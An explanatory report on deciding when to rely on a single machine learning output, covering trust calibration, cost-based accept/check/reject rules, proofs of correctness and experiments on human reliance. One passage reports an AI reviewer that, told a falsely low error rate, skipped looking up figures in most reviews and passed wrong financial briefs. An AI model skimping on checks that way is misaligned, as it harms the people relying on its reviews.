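# Deciding when to rely on a machine learning output where errors are costly, and whether a proof should change the decision

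## What does it mean to trust one output of a model by the right amount?

A machine learning model takes an input and returns an output, such as a diagnosis for a scan, an answer to an algebra question, a summary of a contract, or a program for a written request. Developers judge a model by how often it is right on many test cases, but its users have to decide whether to rely on a single output. A doctor with a diagnosis for one patient's scan must choose whether to act on it, usually before anyone knows if it is correct. Psychologists and engineers have studied such decisions since the 1980s, first with automatic controls and decision aids and later with learned models. Over the same period, theoretical computer scientists worked out how a machine can supply a proof with a single answer, so that the user need not rely on the machine's past accuracy.

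Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, illustrate the problem with Bob, a student preparing for an algebra exam. Bob cannot solve one question, so he asks a large language model, which answers 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests. Should he believe this answer?

The score measures the model's accuracy over a large collection of questions. If Bob's question were a random draw from that collection, and he knew nothing else about it, 90% would be a fair estimate of the chance that 42 is right. But Bob found the question hard, and the model may do worse on hard questions. Even if 90% is a fair estimate, he can't tell from it whether 42 is right. The same would be true if the model scored 99%, though an error would be less likely.

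### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review on which much later work builds, define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Bob's trust is how far he thinks he can depend on the model, and his reliance is writing down 42. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. The sequence can break at any point. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a machine they doubt. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Mary, a driver who doubts her satellite navigation but follows it to an unfamiliar place because the alternative is no guidance.

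An experiment measures reliance only if it records people's choices, because a questionnaire measures trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people accept the right outputs. People can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

The terms for bad reliance come from research on automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which become common when designers don't account for how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and the alarm also sounds in 1% of the hours without a fault. Operators then hear about ten false alarms for every real fault, and they learn to ignore the alarm. Lee and See give examples of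 both misuse and disuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

For a model that returns one output at a time, over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses "overreliance" more broadly, to include giving a system a task that the user should have kept.

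Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust and how likely the output is to be right. The idea goes back to Bonnie Muir's 1987 work on decision aids. Lee and See add resolution and specificity, which a user's trust can lack even when its general level is well matched. A user has poor resolution if they trust a model that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is high when trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system, as when a user trusts a model's algebra but doubts its geometry. Bob needs as much specificity as possible, because his trust has to fit a single answer.

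### Guarantees on average and guarantees for one input

Statisticians have an exact version of Bob's difficulty. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range, such as "your blood pressure should go down by 10 to 15 points". Write X for what the doctor knows about a patient, Y for the eventual result and C(X) for the range. A guarantee on average has the form

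P( Y is in C(X) ) ≥ 95%,

where the probability runs over all the patients who might walk in. A guarantee for one input fixes the patient:

P( Y is in C(X), given X = x ) ≥ 95%, for practically every x.

A doctor's forecasts can meet the average guarantee and still be wrong for every patient under 25. If those patients make up 4% of the total and the doctor's ranges hold for 99% of the others, the overall figure is still 95%, even though none of the young patients can rely on their own forecast.

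A doctor who has only past data and makes no assumptions about how patients vary cannot get the stronger guarantee with ranges narrow enough to use, because this patient might break the pattern. Earlier proofs, which Barber and colleagues restate, show that for continuous data any method that meets the guarantee must give ranges of infinite expected length. Barber and colleagues then considered a compromise, a 95% guarantee for every group that contains at least a tenth of all patients. One crude way to get it is to widen the ranges until they hold for 99.5% of patients overall. Even if all the errors fall inside one group of a tenth, that group's error rate is then 5%. They proved that no method does essentially better than this kind of widening. Doing better requires restricting the groups beforehand, for instance to patients who resemble one another.

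Amit and colleagues describe a second user, Alice, who needs one output in a high-risk setting. She could estimate the model's average accuracy from a set of solved examples, but that would guarantee nothing about this particular output. For some tasks, though, she can run a verifier, a procedure that queries the model about its output and rejects a wrong one with high probability, whatever the input and whatever model produced it. This property is called soundness. The proof rate, which is the share of inputs for which the model gives an output and a proof that the verifier accepts, is still an average and depends on which inputs turn up. This doesn't conflict with the statisticians' impossibility result, because their doctor must give every patient a range based on other patients' histories, whereas Alice's verifier examines the output itself and can reject it.

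*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines the same question for earlier methods of checking models, namely whether the guarantee limits false acceptance against every possible strategy of the party supplying the answer, or only the average error over some set of tasks. The difference is large for a user with a single output, but the word "guarantee" is used for both.

### Calibrated models and calibrated users

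Many models can attach a probability to an output. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the outputs it marks 80% should be correct. Users of a calibrated model may still trust an output too much or too little, because they may never see the probability or may judge the answer by how fluent it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. Matching the type of explanation to the model's confidence narrowed the gap between the two, but people's confidence generally still had a larger calibration error than the models'.

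Calibration is also an average. A model that is right 70% of the time and marks every output "70%" is perfectly calibrated, but its marks don't help Bob tell which outputs are wrong. For that he needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right outputs than on wrong ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores calibration and discrimination separately, on the view that good average performance has limited value if users cannot anticipate the failures.

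The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average of 0.79 from a 2024 study of one confidence method over 30 pairings of model and task. It also illustrates the effect of weak discrimination with a model that has a well-calibrated confidence signal and is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct ones.

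Users can fail in the same way. Suppose a model returns 100 outputs, of which 70 are right, and three people each accept 70 of the 100.

| How the user chooses which 70 to accept | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tells right from wrong | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 49 | 21 | 21 |
| Picks as badly as possible | 40 | 30 | 30 |

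An observer who saw only the acceptance rate would think all three users had matched their reliance to the model's accuracy. Someone who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones has no good reason to match the two. If the second user's own answers are right half the time, replacing the 30 rejected outputs with them adds 15 right answers to the 49 among the accepted outputs, for a total of 64. Accepting everything would have yielded 70.

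In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn this into a method for analysing experiments. They define the reliance level as how often the person goes with the model when the two disagree. They then compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Part of the shortfall, which they call reliance loss, comes from accepting too many or too few outputs. To find the rest, they make the ideal decision-maker accept outputs at the person's own rate. Any gap that remains is discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the wrong outputs. The differences between the rows of the table are all discrimination loss.

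The method led Guo and colleagues to reinterpret a well-known experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with a model's help. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the model. Guo and colleagues found that people did accept the model's answers somewhat too often, but that this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the model's answers on the wrong questions. The main estimate overstates how well an ideal decision-maker would do, because it in effect lets that decision-maker learn from the test data, but a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions. If Guo and colleagues are right, a general warning to trust the model less would have done little to help those participants.

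### Grading a decision by its outcome or by its strategy

Over-reliance and under-reliance, as defined above, depend on how a decision turned out, but researchers disagree about which decisions to count. Suppose Bob had worked out 42 himself before the model returned 42. A common scoring method counts his final answer as appropriate reliance, although the model changed nothing. A stricter method, which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, counts only cases where either the person's first answer or the model's was right, but not both. It measures whether the person switched from a wrong answer to the right one or kept a right answer against wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each method and two using a third, so over-reliance rates from different experiments are often not comparable.

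Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading reliance by its outcome, because the outcome depends on luck and isn't known when the person decides. They describe two loan applications with identical details, for which a model gives the same forecast that the borrower will repay. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Graded by outcome, a bank officer who accepted both forecasts relied appropriately once and over-relied once, even though the two decisions were the same. Fok and Weld would instead grade the strategy, so that reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the output when the model can be expected to do better than the person, and rejects it otherwise. Someone who is right 60% of the time and has no firm view of the case should accept the output of a model that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the model is wrong.

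A user's expectation that an output is correct depends on what the user knows. It may be based only on the model's record, but it can also account for the particular case, as when experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. It can also depend on the output itself. For example, a user who knows that a model almost never gives false positives can accept its positive results and check the negative ones carefully.

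Grading by outcome is also a poor measure of how good the final decisions are. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes. On their own, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their model is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is. Each accepts its right outputs and does the rest alone, so Avery reaches 10% + 90% × 80% = 82%, and Blake 55%. Graded by outcome, both rely on the model almost perfectly, even though Blake's final decisions are much less accurate.

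The case against judging the user by outcomes is convincing, though a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis still has reason to count them. Judging the user by strategy also has weaknesses. A user who misjudges her own accuracy can follow the rule faithfully and do badly. The rule also excuses someone who accepts every output of a model with a better record than her own, even when a ten-second check would have exposed an error. A fuller standard has to include whether she should have checked, which depends on the effort of checking and the harm a mistake would do.

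### What may come with an output

How well a user can do by either standard depends a good deal on what information comes with the output. Often there is none, and Bob has only the number 42, the model's test score and his own sense of algebra. A confidence score adds a probability, which helps him to the extent that it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

An explanation gives reasons for the output, such as worked steps in plain language or the items in a loan file that most affected a forecast. It can be persuasive and wrong, as Amit and colleagues warn. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the output. A source is a document that the user can read independently of the model. If a model gives "Ulm" as Albert Einstein's birthplace and cites a passage in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can read the passage to find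 out whether the answer is right.

A certificate is extra information that lets someone check a stated claim about the output, and a proof of correctness is the strongest kind. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze. Finding a way through may take a long search, but if the model draws a path, anyone can follow it to the exit without knowing how the model found it. If the path runs into a wall, the check shows that this path is wrong, but not that the maze has no way through.

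How well Bob can check the answer depends on the question. If it asked for a number that solves an equation, he can put 42 into the equation and see whether the two sides are equal. If it asked how many prime numbers there are up to 181, the answer is again 42, but he can't check it from the number alone. A list of 42 primes would show that there are at least that many, but he would still need a reason to believe the list is complete.

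## When should a user accept, check or set aside an output?

A user can accept an output, check it before acting, or set it aside and do the task without the model. With even rough estimates of the expected loss from each option, the user can choose by arithmetic. Take a programmer who asks a model to write a program. Let p be the chance that the program is right and L the loss from using a wrong one. Let H be the expected loss from writing the program by hand, including the effort and the programmer's own mistakes. A check takes effort c, counted in the same units as the losses, and passes a wrong program with probability q. Assume for now that right programs always pass and that the programmer rewrites by hand any program that fails.

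| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept | (1 − p)L |
| Set aside | H |
| Check | c + (1 − p)[qL + (1 − q)H] |

The term in square brackets covers the two possible outcomes of checking a wrong program. Either the error goes unnoticed and causes damage, or the programmer catches it and has to write the program after all.

Suppose a model writes a correct program 95% of the time, a wrong program takes 100 hours to fix, and writing one by hand takes 8 hours. A review takes 2 hours and misses one wrong program in ten, and the programmer rewrites by hand any wrong program she catches. Accepting the output takes 0.05 × 100 = 5 hours on average, setting it aside takes 8, and checking it takes 2 + 0.05 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 8) = 2.86, so she should check. If the program is a throwaway script, the model may be no more accurate, but an error would waste only 20 hours. Accepting then takes 1 hour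 on average and checking takes 2.46, so she should use the program without reviewing it.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did a similar calculation for professional work. On 220 tasks from 44 occupations, an experienced professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to judge a model's version. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, produced its version in about four and a half minutes, and graders preferred it to the professional's in 39% of comparisons. If the professional reviews every output and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than working alone. With the older GPT-4o, whose version graders preferred in 12.5% of comparisons, this routine was slower than working alone.

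These figures understate how often the models' outputs are usable, since an output can be usable without being better than an expert's. But reviewing outputs would take time even with a better model. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that even if every GPT-5 output had been acceptable, the professional would have worked at most 3.6 times faster, because reading each one would still have taken 109 minutes.

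### Chow's rule and the two thresholds

If checking is not an option, the user accepts the output when (1 − p)L is less than H, that is, when p is above 1 − H/L. C. K. Chow gave this rule in 1970 for machines that sort cases into classes and may decline to sort a doubtful one. Chow set the loss from an error at 1 and the loss from rejecting a case at a fraction of that. The programmer's fraction is 8/100, so she should accept any program that is more than 92% likely to be right. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection loss that varies from case to case, as it does for a user who finds some tasks harder than others.

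To apply the rule, a user only needs to know which side of the threshold a case falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same whether p is 88% or 96%.

Developers can give the same rule to the model itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a language model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With t at 92%, the penalty is 11.5 points. The programmer faces the same ratio, because she gains 8 hours by accepting a correct program and loses 92 by accepting a wrong one, compared with writing it herself. This scoring rule rewards a model for abstaining when it is likely to be wrong, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that it doesn't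 ensure that the model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right.

When a check is available, the user needs two thresholds instead of one. Checking is worthwhile only if the expected saving, (1 − p)(1 − q)(L − H), is more than c. With her numbers, the programmer should accept a program without review only if it is more than 97.6% likely to be right. Below about 65%, she should discard it without review, because she will probably have to write the program anyway. Between those thresholds, she should review it. She should therefore review both a program that is 95% likely to be right, which she would accept under Chow's rule, and one that is 70% likely to be right, which she would discard.

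If the review took more than about 6.6 hours, it would never be worth doing, and she would have only Chow's two options. Fok and Weld say that users of most models that come with explanations are in this position, because they have no easy way to verify the advice and must either trust it blindly or disregard it.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that the best policy has this two-threshold form when an automatic score that takes few resources is calibrated and a full check, which takes many, determines whether the output is correct. The score avoids more full checks when it is often close to 0 or 1, because those outputs don't need one. In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, running the full check on every step solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 full checks per puzzle, while running it selectively solved 43.1% with 2.87.

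### Adding a proof

The model might also supply, with some of its programs, a proof that the program meets its specification. A computer checks the proof in 0.1 hours and never passes a wrong program, so q is 0, assuming the specification is correct. The programmer uses every program that has a valid proof and writes the others by hand. If the proof rate is 90%, she expects to spend 0.1 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.9 hours, less than a third of the 2.86 hours for fallible human review. If it is 60%, she expects to spend 0.1 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.3 hours, which is worse than human review. The two methods break even at a proof rate of about 65%.

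So under this policy, sound proofs keep out wrong programs but help little if the model seldom supplies them, because right programs without proofs are rejected too. At a proof rate of 60%, the model is still right 95 times in 100, so the programmer needlessly rewrites the 35 right programs that arrive without a proof. The cost formula above left out these false rejections. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) treats the choice among checks as a balance of price, false acceptances and false rejections. A proof checker can have a low price and few false acceptances but still produce many false rejections.

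When there is no proof, Amit and colleagues suggest asking the model again or finding a better model. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of yielding a proof, a second attempt would raise the chance of getting at least one to 84%. But if the model can always prove its answer on 60% of tasks and never on the rest, asking again does not help.

The programmer could also review the unproved programs instead of rewriting them. At a proof rate of 60%, 35 of the 40 unproved programs in every hundred are right, so each has an 87.5% chance of being right, which is within the range where checking is worthwhile. Reviewing them reduces her total to 1.76 hours, well below the total for human review alone. At a proof rate of 90%, only ten programs in every hundred lack a proof and five of those are wrong, so she does better to write those ten by hand. A missing proof is therefore stronger evidence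 of an error when proofs are more common. The calculation assumes that her review catches errors among unproved programs as well as it does among all programs, which may be optimistic if the unproved ones are also the hardest to read.

### Measuring reliance in lost payoff

The same kind of reasoning can show where people's decisions go wrong. Guo and colleagues separate two losses. Reliance loss corresponds roughly to setting the threshold in the wrong place, and discrimination loss to not knowing which outputs are doubtful.

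They measure both losses against the most that combining the person and the model could gain. The lower benchmark is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average. The upper benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the person's answer and the model's in each case. The difference is the maximum gain. Measuring losses this way is more informative than comparing acceptance rates. If the person and the model were both guessing, for example, every acceptance rate would give equally bad results, so a "wrong" rate would cause no loss.

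Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The model was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from their judgments, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and model doing better together. They also reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the model's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have improved how often they followed the model, but not their choice of when to follow it.

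The framework's decision-maker can only choose between two answers, with no option to check. In this framework, explanations are worthless to an ideal decision-maker because they contain nothing it could not work out from the case and the model's answer. By that reasoning, a mathematical proof would be worthless too, since an ideal reasoner who had the problem would already know the solution. Proofs are valuable to people because people cannot work everything out, and in the programmer's calculation that value appears as a lower c and q.

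### What information is worth

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of a piece of information as the improvement in expected payoff for someone who makes the best possible use of it. Their example is whether to take an umbrella. Being caught in the rain without one is a loss of 100, and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50. If the chance of rain is 40%, the expected loss is 40 without the umbrella and 30 with it, so taking it is better. A perfect forecast would reduce the expected loss from 30 to zero, so it is worth 30. A forecast that could only move the chance to 35% or 45% is worth nothing, because taking the umbrella is still better at either chance.

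Looking for a proof is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. With the throwaway script, an error loses the programmer 20 hours and the proof rate is 60%. An unproved program is 87.5% likely to be right, so accepting it loses her 2.5 hours on average, compared with 3.15 for reviewing it. She should accept the program with or without a proof, so looking for one wastes 0.1 hours. When an error loses her 100 hours, the same proofs save her 1.1 hours per program, after subtracting the time spent on proof checks, because programs with a proof no longer need a review.

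The value of a model's output to a user also depends on what the user already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that a benchmark score reflects the value of a model's output alone, while a user needs the value of the output combined with their own knowledge. Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two equally accurate models. One model used two features of each house that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them, while the other used only features that people could understand.

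The model with the extra information reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the other model reduced them by 5.96, a small difference with overlapping margins of error. When the display also highlighted where the model had information that people lacked, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points. The researchers built the difference between the models into the design, so the experiment is a proof of concept.

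People also may not use all the information in a model's predictions. For a set of real and faked videos, Guo and colleagues estimated that a model's predictions contained about 65% of the available decision value, and people's unaided judgments about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgments still contained only about 30%.

### When the numbers are hard to get

p is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed exact knowledge of the probabilities, and that later work found his rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. A user can estimate the model's error rate by checking a sample of its outputs, but showing that errors are rare takes many checks. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 2.4% at which the programmer may stop reviewing, she needs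 about 123 programs in a row with no error, which takes about 246 hours of thorough review. Once she stops reviewing, she no longer learns whether the model has got worse. Kiyani and colleagues address this by sending a small random share of confident cases to the thorough check.

Overestimating a model's reliability can do more harm than underestimating it. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an error shrinks steadily with time. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, a user who thinks the model ten times more reliable than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per task, counting the damage from missed errors, while a user who thinks it ten times less reliable loses about 7 minutes. The exact figures depend on the assumed search, but for any kind of search an over-trusting user works no slower and lets through at least as many errors.

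Lijo tested how a stated error rate affects checking by an AI reviewer, a language model that checked figures in another model's financial briefs. Of the drafts, 30% contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Under the time values Lijo set, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to 135 minutes of later damage. People might respond differently.

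Errors are also more common on some kinds of task than on others. In *GDPval*, models won fewer comparisons on longer tasks, and their win rates differed widely between occupations. Suppose the programmer's 95% is an average over equal numbers of simple programs, at 99%, and complicated ones, at 91%. If she can tell them apart, she should accept the simple ones and review the others, which lowers her average time per program from 2.86 to 2.27 hours. If she has sampled only simple programs, she will wrongly conclude that she can stop reviewing. Even the method of Kiyani and colleagues controls errors only on average over all cases.

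Some errors do much more harm than others. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate GPT-5's failures, the experts rated about 3% as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause injury. The most common rating was acceptable but worse than the human version. The paper's estimates of time saved leave out the harm from catastrophic failures. Suppose 97 of every 100 wrong programs lose the programmer 10 hours each and the other three lose her 3,000 each. The average is still about 100 hours, but those three programs account for nine tenths of the lost time. If her review misses ten of the hundred, including those three, she loses an average of 6.9 hours per program by reviewing and 5 by accepting everything. She therefore needs to know whether her review catches the most harmful errors, as well as its overall error rate.

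Finally, the person who decides may not bear the loss. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who chooses between the same three options in her own interest, while her employer has more at stake. They show how to fit the model using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases. With an AI system's help, the figure was 39.5%, a drop of two cases that may be due to chance, but the average case took a third less time. If the drop is real, the time saved is worth it only if the harm from a case with a mistake is equivalent to losing less than about six times the time it takes to read a case unaided. The clinician, the hospital and the patient may each judge that harm differently.

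Huang and colleagues also prove that a better model can leave the employer worse off. In the programmer's example, suppose an error loses her 20 hours but loses her company 100. With a model that is right 80% of the time, reviewing is worthwhile for her, and the company's expected loss is 5.4 hours per program. If the model improves to 85%, reviewing is no longer worthwhile for her, so she accepts everything and the company's expected loss rises to 15 hours.

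## How do people in fact decide whether to accept an output?

Few people calculate an expected loss before they accept an answer. In experiments, their decisions depend on cues that are easy to notice, such as how sure they already feel and whether the model agrees with them. They often skip a check even when it would take only a few seconds.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles for which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 others could consult a chatbot. Without telling participants, the researchers set the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly, picked at random,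 and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

Participants opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 80% of the time. That figure overstates its influence, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer alone. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The 14.3-point drop from 45.8% to 31.5% includes puzzles on which people didn't open the chatbot. If having it available made no difference on those puzzles, its wrong answers reduced accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people opened it.

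Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption "cognitive surrender". In an interview with Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, which does one piece of arithmetic while the person stays in charge of the reasoning. But the experiments mainly recorded people's answers, so they cannot show whether someone who followed the chatbot had stopped thinking or had thought about its argument and found it convincing.

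### Time pressure and stakes

A deadline did not noticeably increase people's reliance on the chatbot in a second experiment by Shaw and Nave. They gave about half of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. This group consulted the chatbot about as often as the others and adopted its wrong answers at about the same rate, 72.3% against 74.6%. The deadline reduced accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9%, partly because an unfinished puzzle counted as wrong. It also made a correct chatbot more helpful. Under the deadline, people solved 32.6% of puzzles without the chatbot, while those who consulted it at least twice solved 71.3% when it was set to be right and 12.1% when it was set to be wrong.

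In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart. They still adopted more than half of the wrong answers. Because the payment and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

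### Confidence, agreement and wording

People tend to reject right advice when they are confident in their own answer and accept wrong advice when they are unsure, according to *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 recent works. An experiment in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) shows how easily that confidence can shift. In it, 206 people forecast how well business students had done and saw the forecasts of a more accurate statistical model. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay.

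Some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to meet stricter rules. The looser rule raised people's confidence in their own forecasts from 2.67 to 3.20 on a five-point scale. It hardly changed their confidence in the model, even though the model's forecasts would also meet the looser rule more easily. Fewer people chose the model under the looser rule.

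People are also strongly influenced by whether an output agrees with their own answer. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people answered science questions with two options, saw a simulated assistant's answer and could then revise their own. When the assistant agreed with them, they almost always kept their answer. This is partly sensible. People were right 67% of the time alone and the assistant 71%, and the assistant's errors were random, so an answer that both gave should have been right about 83% of the time. But about one such answer in six would still be wrong, and the person would have no warning. Agreement with a real model is weaker evidence if the model makes the same mistakes as people do, such as saying that the ball costs 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem.

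Fluent wording is a poor guide to whether an output is correct. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out that right and wrong answers can be equally fluent and confident. Samu and colleagues describe an experiment on loan decisions (He and colleagues, 2025) in which conversational explanations increased people's trust and over-reliance, especially when the explanations sounded human. The explanations added content as well as style, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from wording alone.

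### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst and colleagues mainly studied how people respond to seeing a model make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people were given the same task, forecasting students' success. Before choosing whose forecasts would determine their pay, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it.

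People who had seen the model's forecasts were less confident in it, even though it usually outperformed the human. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better than the human. Seeing their own errors did not reliably reduce people's confidence in themselves. The same pattern appeared when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues called this reluctance to rely on the model "algorithm aversion".

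*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. They did so when estimating a quantity from a picture and when forecasting romantic attraction or the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

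The findings known as "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" conflict less than their names suggest. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in its forecasts than in human ones, much like Logg's participants. People may start with high expectations of a machine, lower them sharply after seeing it make an error, and favour their own judgement throughout. Dietvorst's participants also had to choose a forecaster before seeing the forecasts they would be paid for, so their choices don't show how they would have treated a particular output.

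Recent reviews mostly attribute the conflict to differences between situations. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and the task did not call for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred a human. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a mild average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion changes quickly, depends on context and often results from how researchers study it.

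*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, also rejects the idea that people generally avoid or follow algorithms. It adds that people sometimes refuse to use an algorithm on principle, for example because they object to a machine making a certain kind of decision at all. These reviews are more informative about whether people prefer to consult a machine or a human than about how they judge single outputs, since someone can prefer a model and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

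### When trust falls but reliance does not

People may rely on a system about as much even after they have clearly lost trust in it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of studies of risky decisions, concludes that people who report less trust do not consistently rely on a system less. It also notes that few studies measured what people did after a system's performance got worse.

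Srinivasan and Thomason's results seem to show the opposite. Their participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each problem, and the rating predicted what they did on the next one. Doctors diagnosing written cases accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across the three versions of the experiment, the correlation between trust and switching to the assistant's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

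Those correlations are so high partly because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all participants and compared the average behaviour at each trust level. Trust can predict reliance across a group because trusting people switch more often than sceptical ones, even if a change in one person's trust has little effect on what that person does. Someone whose trust falls may also keep relying on the output because they have no better option, like Mary with her satellite navigation.

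### When a person and a model do better together

If people were good at choosing which outputs to accept, a person with a model would usually do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this with 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with a model did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the second result disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are included.

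How well a person and a model performed together depended most on which was better alone. The pair usually outperformed both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but usually did worse than the model when the model was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks for which one research team used the same design and an equally accurate model.

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
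|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

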